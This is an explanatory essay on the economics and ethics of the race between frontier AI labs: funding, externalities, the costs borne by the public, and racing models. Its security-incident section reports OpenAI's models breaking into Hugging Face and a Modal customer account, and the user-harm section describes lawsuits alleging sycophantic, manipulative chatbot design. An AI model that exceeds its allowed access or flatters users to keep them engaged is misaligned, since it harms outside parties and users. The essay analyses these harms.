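# Who bears the costs of the race between AI labs, and the ethics of funding it

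## The companies, their funders and the idea of an external cost

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems, which can write software, do research and work for long stretches without supervision. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the part of Alphabet that makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok and belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

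These companies are racing to build the next system first. Winning is worth so much to each of them that each has a reason to spend less time or money on safety than it would without competitors. Their leaders also think the technology could do enormous harm. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence public statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Investors have continued to fund the companies' development of AI since then.

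The first question is whether the public bears costs that the racing labs and their funders do not, which is mostly a matter of economics and law. The second is what the funders owe everyone else, which is mostly a matter of ethics. Answering one does not settle the other, because a cost can fall on strangers even when nobody has acted wrongly, as when a hospital's ambulances wake its neighbors at night.

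### External costs and limited liability

An external cost, or externality, is a cost of an activity that falls on people who neither carry out the activity nor get paid for bearing the cost. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river. Suppose, with invented figures, that a paint factory saves $1 million a year by dumping untreated waste in the water, and that fishermen downstream lose $3 million a year in catch. The district as a whole is $2 million a year worse off, but the owners have no financial reason to stop, because the fishermen's losses don't appear in the factory's accounts.

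Internalising the cost means making the party that causes it bear it. A court could order the factory to compensate the fishermen. A government could tax each tonne of waste, require insurance with a premium that rises with the danger, or order the factory to treat its waste. If the owners had to pay $3 million for the damage, they would choose the $1 million treatment plant instead. If treatment cost $5 million, they would pay for the damage and keep polluting. Most economists would accept that outcome, though some fishermen would object to it.

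Many of the costs that worry people about frontier AI are chances of harm, which makes them harder to see than dead fish. Economists value a risk by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. A plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $3 billion accident therefore imposes an expected cost of $3 million a year, the same as the fishermen's loss and just as external. But the plant's neighbours may go decades without noticing anything, unlike the factory's neighbours, who notice every year.

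Limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, makes this worse. When a company owes more than it owns, its creditors and the people it has injured divide what is left but cannot take the shareholders' houses or savings. The rule is defensible because few people would buy a small piece of a large company they cannot supervise if they might have to answer for all its debts. If V is the value of everything the company owns minus everything it owes, including damages, its shares are worth V when V is positive and zero when V is negative.

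An example, again with invented numbers, shows how that affects an investor's sums. An investor pays $100 for all of a small company. Nine times in ten, its project works and the company is then worth $150. One time in ten, the project fails, the company is worth nothing, and an accident does $900 of damage to the neighbours.

- The investor's average result is 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100, a gain of $35.
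- The neighbours' average result is 0.1 × $900, a loss of $90.
- Taken together, they lose $55.

An investor who had to pay for the accident would turn the project down, but one with limited liability would take it. If the accident were a hundred times worse, at $90,000, the neighbours' expected loss would rise to $9,000, but the investor would still expect to gain $35. If success made the company worth $15,000 instead of $150, though, the investor would keep the whole increase. Once a company has run out of money, further harm costs its owners nothing. This is the root of what lawyers and economists call the judgment-proof problem.

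Every ordinary corporation has limited liability, and most pose little danger to anyone. A frontier lab is different because it could cause far more harm than it could ever pay for. Its shareholders do have some stake in safety beyond their money, since a catastrophe that kills millions might kill them too. But each of them bears only one person's share of that danger, while the gains are divided among far fewer people.

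Some labs have adopted a legal form meant to reduce the pressure to put profit first. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, lists what the directors have to weigh: the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors with that duty can give up some profit for safety without breaching their duty to shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raises the possibility that investors will mark the shares down for it. The duty does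 not by itself make the company bear the costs it imposes on others. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only shareholders above a minimum holding sue to enforce the balance, so it gives no new claim to a stranger whom the company injures.

### Who supplies the money

The people and institutions that pay for frontier AI differ a good deal in what they risk and in how much say they get.

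| Funder | Puts in | Can lose | Can influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders and staff | Work, partly in return for shares | Jobs and the value of their shares | Daily decisions; at some labs, the deciding votes |
| Venture investors | Cash for new shares, often years before a public listing | The stake | The terms of the deal, sometimes a board seat |
| Cloud and chip companies | Cash, and computing power on long contracts | The stake, unpaid bills and a big customer | Price and supply of hardware |
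| Lenders | Loans and bond purchases | The loan and its interest | Interest rates and loan conditions |
| Buyers of new shares | Cash that goes to the company | The purchase price | A vote, and whether the sale succeeds |
| Holders of existing shares | Nothing further | The current value of the shares | A vote, and the choice to sell |
| Savers in index funds | Savings, through a fund that buys automatically | Part of a pension | Very little; the fund manager votes |
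| Donors | Gifts | The gift | Conditions on the gift |
| Governments | State investment funds, contracts, tax breaks | Public money | The law itself |

Investing in an AI company can bring little control over it. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders hold a single special share that has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so people who buy ordinary shares cannot outvote them on those matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

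Venture investors have a different kind of leverage, because a young company that cannot raise its next round may have to close. That leverage shrinks as the company builds up cash. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. A lab with that much cash can keep operating even if many investors refuse to fund it.

The cloud and chip companies are unusual investors because they sell to the labs they fund. Fortune (2026) estimated in June that Amazon, which rents computing power to Anthropic, owned a mid-to-high-teens percentage of the company, worth roughly $135 billion to $160 billion. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on that stake in the first quarter. Google, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC then signed up as early buyers in Anthropic's November share sale (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4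 trillion valuation*). Parekh's *AI* (2026) put the chip supply chain's planned purchase at $26 billion.

The money in such deals can return to the company that invested it. For example, a chip company might pay a lab $10 billion for shares, and the lab might spend that money on the company's chips. The chip company then has both the shares and $10 billion in sales. This is not improper, and the lab does get its chips, but if the lab fails, its supplier loses an investment and a customer at once. According to the registration statement, these partners mostly hold non-voting Anthropic shares, so any influence they have comes from supplying the hardware.

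Lenders mostly fund the labs indirectly, by lending to cloud companies and to developers that build data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. A developer with a weak credit rating persuades a strong technology company to sign a long lease, then borrows against it. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a Federal Reserve report that traced who holds the resulting debt. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier slices. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, developers, utilities and others in the chain. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that "it is hard to know where risk resides."

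Whether a share purchase funds a lab depends on who is selling. In the primary market, a company sells new shares and keeps the money. In the secondary market, one investor sells existing shares to another, and the company gets nothing. Most public offerings mix the two. Anthropic (2026) priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. About 956 million of them were new, so about $79 billion went to the company and $2 billion to earlier holders, before fees. Secondary buyers can still help the company a little by pushing up the share price, which lets it raise the same cash later with fewer shares and makes the shares it gives its staff worth more.

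Savers often fund the AI race without knowing it. Anyone with a fund that tracks the American stock market already owns a small stake in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the fund has to buy any company added to its index. As Axios had anticipated, SpaceX's listing in June gave investors a first look at new rules on when an index admits a company. OpenAI and Anthropic stood to join indexes in the same way.

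Donors mattered most at the start. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and in 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million and received a seat on its board. The same amount would buy almost no influence today. Governments fund AI companies in several ways. Singapore's state investment fund GIC owns Anthropic shares, for example, and public agencies buy AI services. Governments are also the only funders that can set rules for everyone.

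### How much money there is

In June, CNBC put the biggest technology companies' 2026 spending on the AI build-out at about $750 billion, according to *Big Tech's $750 Billion AI Debt Binge* (Ehsan, 2026). Until recently, these companies paid for such investments with cash from their own businesses. To a large extent they still do, but that cash no longer covers all the spending. Amazon's business brought in $42.4 billion of cash in the quarter that ended in September, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*), leaving a gap of about $35 billion. Alphabet also spent more than it took in.

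Borrowing fills much of the gap. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023. That was about 31% of all the investment-grade debt non-financial companies had issued that year. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives a much smaller figure from the Bank of England, just over $305 billion of bonds, or about 8% of investment-grade corporate issuance. The two figures are compatible because the Bank counts only AI-related bonds from the large cloud companies and compares them with a wider pool of borrowers.

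Selling shares raises less, but the sums are still large. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June listing, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and OpenAI has confidentially filed for its own listing. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that Anthropic's offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

Promises of future payment are larger than any of this. The Fed found that seven big technology companies have signed over $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started. It found another $2 trillion or more in take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer owes the money whether or not it uses the goods, and in guarantees of what a building or its equipment will be worth later. None of it counts as debt on the companies' balance sheets. The Bank of England reached a total of just over $4 trillion for a slightly different list of six companies. *Bank of England Warns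 AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this total includes their existing debt. Both totals are upper limits, because the companies will use much of what they have promised to buy and the payments stretch over many years.

Anthropic alone has $895.4 billion of computing commitments and had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, its sales would take about thirteen years to equal the commitments, although sales have been growing very fast. Its cash in October and the money from its share sale total roughly $210 billion. The rest has to come from customers or new funders. If it does not, the suppliers will be left with the unpaid part, and limited liability will protect shareholders from the suppliers' claims.

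Losses like that are not always external costs. A bond fund that lends to a data centre collects interest for taking the risk, so it has agreed to the possibility that the loan goes bad. A shopkeeper who owns none of the debt, but cannot get a loan because the local bank has lost money on it, was not paid to take that risk. The customer of a life insurer that bought the riskier debt falls between the two, because the customer may get a slightly better return but was not asked about the risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judges that trouble in one part of the system is increasingly likely to spread to others.

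## Listing the costs and finding who pays them

The bond fund, the shopkeeper and the insurance customer differ in whether they agreed to the risk of bad loans and whether anyone pays them for taking it. We can ask the same questions about each of the other costs of the AI race, along with who causes the cost, who bears it, and whether those who bear it also gain from the activity. The last question matters because someone who loses $100 but gains $500 from the same product is better off overall.

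### Harm to users

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a state court. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking. They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). AP's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the incidents may all date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, says some of that version's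 protections don't work as intended.

The states sued under consumer protection laws, which forbid sellers to mislead buyers. They argue that OpenAI misled people about how well it tests ChatGPT for safety. If they are right, users took on more risk than they agreed to when they chose to open the app. Children are in an even weaker position. Florida, which sued in June, alleges that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. It also cites chat logs connected to the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. If Florida is right about ChatGPT's part in that shooting, some of the people harmed weren't using the product.

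The eight states want court orders, civil penalties and damages. Civil penalties normally go to the state, so a case could cost OpenAI enough to make it more careful and still leave an injured family with nothing. The sums can be large. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, quoted the remark when announcing the suit and answered, "we refuse to accept that." Altman is weighing the harm against the benefits, while Bird is talking about the harm alone.

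Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot is worth $200 a year to each of a million users and does $500,000 of harm to each of 100 other people. The gross cost is $50 million and the net gain is $150 million, so banning the chatbot would make people worse off overall. But the 100 injured people are still $50 million worse off unless somebody pays them. Economists who rely on the net figure usually ask only whether the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the losers may reasonably want to know whether they will actually be compensated.

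The benefits are hard to measure. Sales give a rough minimum, since the customers who paid Anthropic $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 presumably expected at least that much value in return, though they may have been too hopeful. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive," with 40% reporting that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). But even small savings are a benefit, and cost cuts don't include better products or anything that people enjoy but don't pay for.

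### Security incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI said that its models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). A later Claims Journal article reported that the same models had also got into a customer's account at Modal, a cloud computing company.

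This is a much clearer external cost than most harm to users. Neither Hugging Face nor the Modal customer had agreed to let OpenAI's models into their systems, and neither was buying anything from OpenAI at the time. The costs of such a break-in include finding out what the intruder did, repairing the systems and reassuring customers.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He instead asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done and for $100 million of computing power. By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. The $100 million is an opening demand, so it is a poor measure of the damage the models did. The owner of a single hacked account has less bargaining power than a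 well-known company that can make such a demand in public.

The eight states' complaints also cover rogue agents. OpenAI says it is reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and has found nothing comparable to the July incident. Some of the states have also asked the courts to restrict work on self-improving models until OpenAI shows that the models share human values, which would go well beyond making the company pay for a break-in.

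### Electricity bills and the neighbours of data centres

Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills. PJM, which runs the power grid for all or part of thirteen states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year. The price rises when expected demand comes close to what the plants can supply, and electricity customers eventually pay it.

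For the year starting in June 2025, the price jumped to about $270 per megawatt-day, from about $29 the year before. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the auction without existing and expected data centres, and attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill to them. Only part of that amount is due to frontier AI, since data centres also run websites, video streaming and ordinary business software. Data centres also pay part of the $9.3 billion themselves, as electricity customers.

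Much of the rest is income shifted from one group to another. Suppose, with invented figures, that households buy 100 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, and that a cluster of new data centres raises the price from $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour. Households then pay $1 billion more a year. If the old power plants cost no more to run, that $1 billion is extra profit for their owners, and the region as a whole has lost nothing. Suppose the data centres' diesel generators also do $100 million of damage to their neighbours' health. The region is then $100 million worse off overall, but its households are $1.1 billion worse off.

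Economists call the first part a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect on other people that works only through prices. They usually leave it out when adding up the total cost of an activity, because one person's higher bill is another's higher income. A government deciding whether the data centres make the region richer or poorer should therefore look at the $100 million, though households deciding how to vote will probably look at their bills. A price rise also does some good if it leads someone to build a new power plant. But when new plants take years to get permission and connect to the grid, customers may pay the owners of old plants higher prices for a long time first.

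Data centres harm their neighbours through noise, exhaust and heavy use of local water. Their property taxes compensate the county, which may spend the money far from the people affected. Neighbours can sometimes shift part of the burden to investors by opposing construction. Delays cost investors money, which gives them a reason to care about the neighbours that they would not otherwise have. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a report that Anthropic's prospectus would warn investors about public hostility.

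### Lost work

AI can replace some of the work people are paid for. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payroll records. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations had not fallen in the same way. The study can't establish how much of the difference AI caused, because interest rates and hiring trends changed in the same years.

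Here too, the worker's loss and society's loss can be very different. In an invented example, a company replaces a translator who earns $60,000 a year with software that costs $10,000. The translator is out of work for six months and then finds a job at $45,000.

- In the first year, the company saves $50,000.
- The translator earns $22,500 instead of $60,000, a loss of $37,500.
- Together they are $12,500 better off, and the gain grows once the translator has a full year's pay.

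So total income rises, but the translator still loses $15,000 a year for as long as the lower wage lasts, which can be a long time. In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania suffered lasting losses averaging 25% of their earnings. They studied factories and offices long before modern AI, but their finding is a good reason to doubt that displaced workers simply find equally good jobs. Unemployment benefit replaces part of the wage for a while. The translator may also gain from cheaper goods, though probably less than $15,000 a year.

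Not all of this is a cost of *racing*. Translators would lose work to good translation software even if a single laboratory developed it slowly. The cost of racing is the difference between a world in which labs race and one in which they develop the same technology more slowly. Suppose there are 100,000 translators, 4,000 retire each year and nobody new joins. If software takes over the work evenly across twenty-five years, retirement accounts for the whole decline. If it takes over in five, only 20,000 have retired by then, and the other 80,000 lose their jobs because of the faster pace. That loss has to be weighed against the benefit to customers, who get cheap translation up to twenty years sooner.

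The comparison changes other entries too. A grid operator with more time could add power plants before the data centres arrived, and a lab with more time could test its agents before the agents got into anyone's account. Florida alleges that OpenAI put speed to market ahead of its users' safety, and Bird accused the company of using children as "lab rats" in a race to be first or biggest. If they could prove these claims, some of the harm to users would count as a cost of racing. How much slower the labs would go without competitors is a question for models of racing.

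### Financial instability

Financial trouble has so far done less damage outside the industry than the sums involved might suggest. In its November report, the Bank of England found that swings in investors' expectations about AI companies' earnings had contributed to market volatility, but that the volatility had spread little between markets, and it judged the British financial system resilient. It also said AI investment had supported global growth, so the people a crash would hurt may be benefiting from the boom now.

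A fall in AI companies' shares would cost shareholders first. If lenders then had to sell other assets, the prices of those assets would fall too, which could force more lenders to sell. Some lenders would stop making loans, and businesses with no connection to AI would cut jobs. This would do more than shift income, because workers would stand idle and sound businesses would close. Taxpayers might also have to rescue a bank.

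The Bank also thinks that AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up real (after-inflation) interest rates around the world. Higher rates mostly move money from borrowers to savers. If rates rose by a quarter of a percentage point, for example, a household with a £200,000 mortgage would eventually pay about £500 more a year, but the country as a whole would not lose that amount. AI is only one possible influence on rates, and the Bank puts more weight on energy prices in explaining the recent rise in Britain.

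AI agents could cause financial trouble more directly. The Bank says that recent incidents have shown how hard they are to control, and that cyber attacks have become a more prominent threat to financial stability. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could leave a bank's customers without access to their money, even if every AI company's loans were sound.

### Catastrophic risk

Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If that happened, everyone alive would bear the harm, including people who have never used AI and people who own no shares in the companies, and nobody could compensate the dead. As Justin Brown writes of the company's share sale in DMNews, "Nobody can buy out of the downside" (*Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026). Investors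 expect a return for their part in taking the risk, while most other people have not been asked about it. Those people also stand to gain if the technology cures diseases or makes them richer, but whether that is enough to justify imposing the risk on them is a question about consent.

This entry is hard to quantify. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's answers and then revise their own. In 18 of 24 areas of risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more if development continues on its present path. Mark Esposito, a co-author of the study, gives this summary in a post shared by data_society (2026), in *Priority AI risks*.

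Adding those chances together would be a mistake. If each of the 18 were exactly 10% and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all described the same possible disaster, it would be 10%. The estimates are also opinions about something with no track record, unlike car accidents or house fires. Using them is still better than assuming the risk is zero because nobody can measure it.

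A small change in the estimated probability of a catastrophic accident can change the total cost enormously. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills eight million people, about a thousandth of humanity. The expected loss is 8,000 lives a year, or $8 billion if each life is valued at $1 million. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is $80 billion, and if it is one in a hundred thousand, $80 million. These numbers are invented, but real estimates differ by at least as much. In a serious attempt to total the costs, this entry could be larger than all the others combined or small enough to ignore.

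Racing may be responsible for all of the chance of catastrophe, or for none of it. If that chance is 2% no matter when the technology arrives, building it sooner adds nothing. If a few more years of safety research would lower the chance to 1.5%, racing adds half a percentage point. Delay would also cause harm, such as the deaths of people whom an earlier medical discovery would have saved.

Focusing only on this entry can obscure other costs. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that warnings of future catastrophe have crowded out attention to what AI is doing to people and their rights now, and that this affects which harms get priority and who is held responsible. They have a point about attention, but an account can list both present and future harms, and a regulator that requires better testing may reduce both.

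### What investors already pay

Investors bear some of these costs, up to the amount they put in, for example when a court orders a lab to pay damages or a borrower fails. Shareholders can also lose a lot when the public hasn't been harmed. According to DMNews, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17, so someone who bought at the opening price was down about 13% by the close. That loss isn't an external cost, because the buyer chose the risk and the seller got the money.

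American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to tell buyers about the risks, and Anthropic did so at unusual length. Risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that they ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

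The section shows how harm to the public can become a loss to investors. Anthropic warns that its models could improve too quickly for its safety measures to keep up, which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and damage the business. It also warns about a serious incident involving another company's AI, which means the labs can harm each other's shareholders as well as the public. A harm that leads to no lawsuit, no new rule and no lost customers costs investors nothing, so a company has little reason to mention it in a prospectus.

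### The Register of AI Risks & Remedies

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, worked with the charity Oxfam to assemble the Register of AI Risks & Remedies. In October 2026 it had 103 entries, drawn from investigations, court proceedings, news stories and technical reports. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) explains that the Register ranks the risks by severity, identifies who bore the costs and assesses how ready the remedies are. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 1,725 risks gathered from 74 existing frameworks, but it mainly catalogues what researchers have thought could go wrong, while Chakravorti is more concerned with people who have already been harmed.

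Three of the examples are a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor who lost skills after relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who labelled disturbing material. The Kenyan case is closely related to a frontier lab's business, since workers there labelled such material to help make ChatGPT safer. The Dutch and Polish cases are real costs of automation, but they involved more specialised systems, and stopping the race between OpenAI and Anthropic would not have prevented them. Anyone using the Register to judge the labs would first have to sort the entries by who built the system.

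A collection like this can't show how common a harm is. A hundred entries might represent a hundred injured people or millions, and the count doesn't include people who used the same systems without trouble. Harms that reach a court or a newspaper are also more likely to be included. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of reported AI incidents, warns that voluntary reporting creates a similar bias. It adds that a scale for single incidents can't capture harm that builds up across many events, such as the loss of jobs. A record of past harm also can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The Register can, however, reveal a victim or a kind of harm that a company's lawyers had no reason to think about.

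Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a "Public Risk Statement", in addition to its prospectus, about the burdens its products could place on everyone else. It would state, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti argues that future investors should want this information too, because productivity gains look better than they are when nobody counts the cost of checking.

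Anthropic has a particular reason to listen because, as a Delaware public benefit corporation, it must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti complains that what the company has published describes effort rather than results. A public risk statement could build on that duty and reach people who own no shares.

Companies might not disclose anything useful in a statement of costs. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in Britain. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% included anything substantive about it. Only seven reports in the whole collection, which starts in 2020, disclosed actual harm. Most of these companies use AI rather than build it, so the comparison with a frontier lab is loose. But labs have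 the same reason to be vague, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation." A statement would probably need set questions and an outside auditor to be useful. Even then, it would help courts, insurers and voters find the costs but wouldn't change who bears them.

### The costs and who pays them

The entries below are not added into a total because some overlap, since a cyber attack could also start a financial crisis, and because some are shifts of income while others are possible deaths.

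| Cost | Who causes it | Who pays | Did they agree? | Does anyone compensate them? | Do they also gain? | What investors lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to users | The lab that designs and sells the chatbot | Users and their families; sometimes bystanders | Adults, if the lab was honest about the risks; children and bystanders, no | Sometimes, after a lawsuit or settlement | Most users do; the worst injured may not | Damages, penalties and customers |
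| Security incidents | The lab whose agents break in | The hacked companies and their customers | No | Hugging Face asked for $100 million of computing power; OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July | Often, as users of AI | Damages and reputation |
| Electricity bills and local burdens | Data-centre owners and the companies that rent from them | Other electricity customers; neighbours | Customers, no; neighbours, sometimes through a local vote | Partly, through local taxes | Some do, through AI services, jobs or land sales | Money, when opposition delays building |
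| Lost work | Labs that sell AI and employers that use it | Workers who lose jobs or pay | Rarely | Partly, through severance and unemployment benefit | Through cheaper goods, often by less than they lose | Usually nothing |
| Financial instability | AI companies that borrow heavily, and their lenders | Investors first; then workers, small borrowers and taxpayers | Investors, yes; the others, no | Investors, through interest and returns; the others, mostly not | From growth while the boom lasts | Usually the first losses, up to what they put in |
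| Catastrophic risk | Labs, with their funders' help | Everyone, including people not yet born | No | No | Perhaps a great deal, if the technology goes well | Their stake, and the same personal danger as anyone else |

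## Working out whether competition adds to the public's risk

A lab can endanger the public even if it has no competitors. To see how much risk competition adds, we can compare what labs do when each decides for itself with what they would do if they could make a binding agreement.

### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs have each built a powerful new system and must choose whether to deploy it now or wait. The winner gets a prize worth 10. If both deploy, each has an even chance of winning, so the prize is worth 5 to each on average. If either lab deploys, there is also a chance of a disaster that would hurt both, and L is each lab's expected loss from it. The numbers are invented. The table shows one lab's results, and the other lab's table is identical.

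| | The other lab waits | The other lab deploys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **This lab waits** | 0 | −L |
| **This lab deploys** | 10 − L | 5 − L |

Suppose L is 8. If the other lab waits, a lab gets 2 by deploying and 0 by waiting. If the other lab deploys, it gets −3 by deploying and −8 by waiting. Deploying is better either way, so both labs deploy and each gets −3, although each would have got 0 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

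Now let L be 15. If the other lab waits, deploying gives −5, so waiting is better. If the other lab deploys, deploying gives −10 and waiting gives −15, so deploying is better. Each lab deploys only if it expects the other to. This is a coordination game, and two labs that trusted each other would both wait.

If L is only 3, each lab gets 2 when both deploy, which is more than the 0 it gets from waiting. They would deploy even if they could sign a binding agreement not to.

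So competition adds nothing to the risk when L is below 5. Between 5 and 10, the labs deploy only because they are competing. Above 10, they deploy only if they distrust each other.

The table leaves out the public's loss, so all four entries would stay the same even if a disaster meant an expected loss of 1,000 for everyone else. With L at 3, the labs would willingly go ahead together and expose the public to that loss, and a race would not be to blame. The table also leaves out the public's benefits, so it can't show whether deployment is a good idea overall. It does show that the labs' fear of disaster protects other people only to the extent that the same disaster would hurt the labs.

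### Cutting safety to win

L is fixed in that game, but real labs can reduce the danger by doing more safety work, which takes time. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and most later models of the race build on theirs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses their set-up. Each lab has a level of capability, which is how fast it could build the technology without precautions. It then chooses a level of safety, which slows it down, and the fastest lab wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its system doesn't cause a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", or how much a lab minds losing to a rival, which ranges from zero, where the lab doesn't care who wins, to one, where it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

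An invented example shows how the labs push each other to cut safety. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability, enmity is 0.5, and each lab knows how capable the other is. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its rival can win by choosing just under 0.6. Winning is then worth almost 0.6 to the rival, while losing is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, so the rival cuts its safety. The leader can stay in front only by cutting its own safety to 0.4, where the rival no longer gains by undercutting it. The chance of disaster is then 60%.

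In general, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity were 0.25, the leader could stay at 0.8. A lead of 0.4 would have the same effect, so a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when teams are added, and that it increases when the teams know more about one another's capabilities.

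In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, a firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first but has less left for safety, which raises the chance of catastrophe. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher chance of catastrophe.

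A simpler contest, in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending on speed, gives some idea why. If a firm has no rivals, spending 1% more on speed doesn't change its chance of winning. For one of two equal firms, it raises that chance by about 0.5%, and for one of ten, by about 0.9%. But a firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins. So the more rivals a firm has, the more attractive speed becomes relative to safety.

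In the model, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda's explanation is "Because other firms are racing," as quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. The labs in the opening game are in the same position when L is 8 and they choose −3 over −8.

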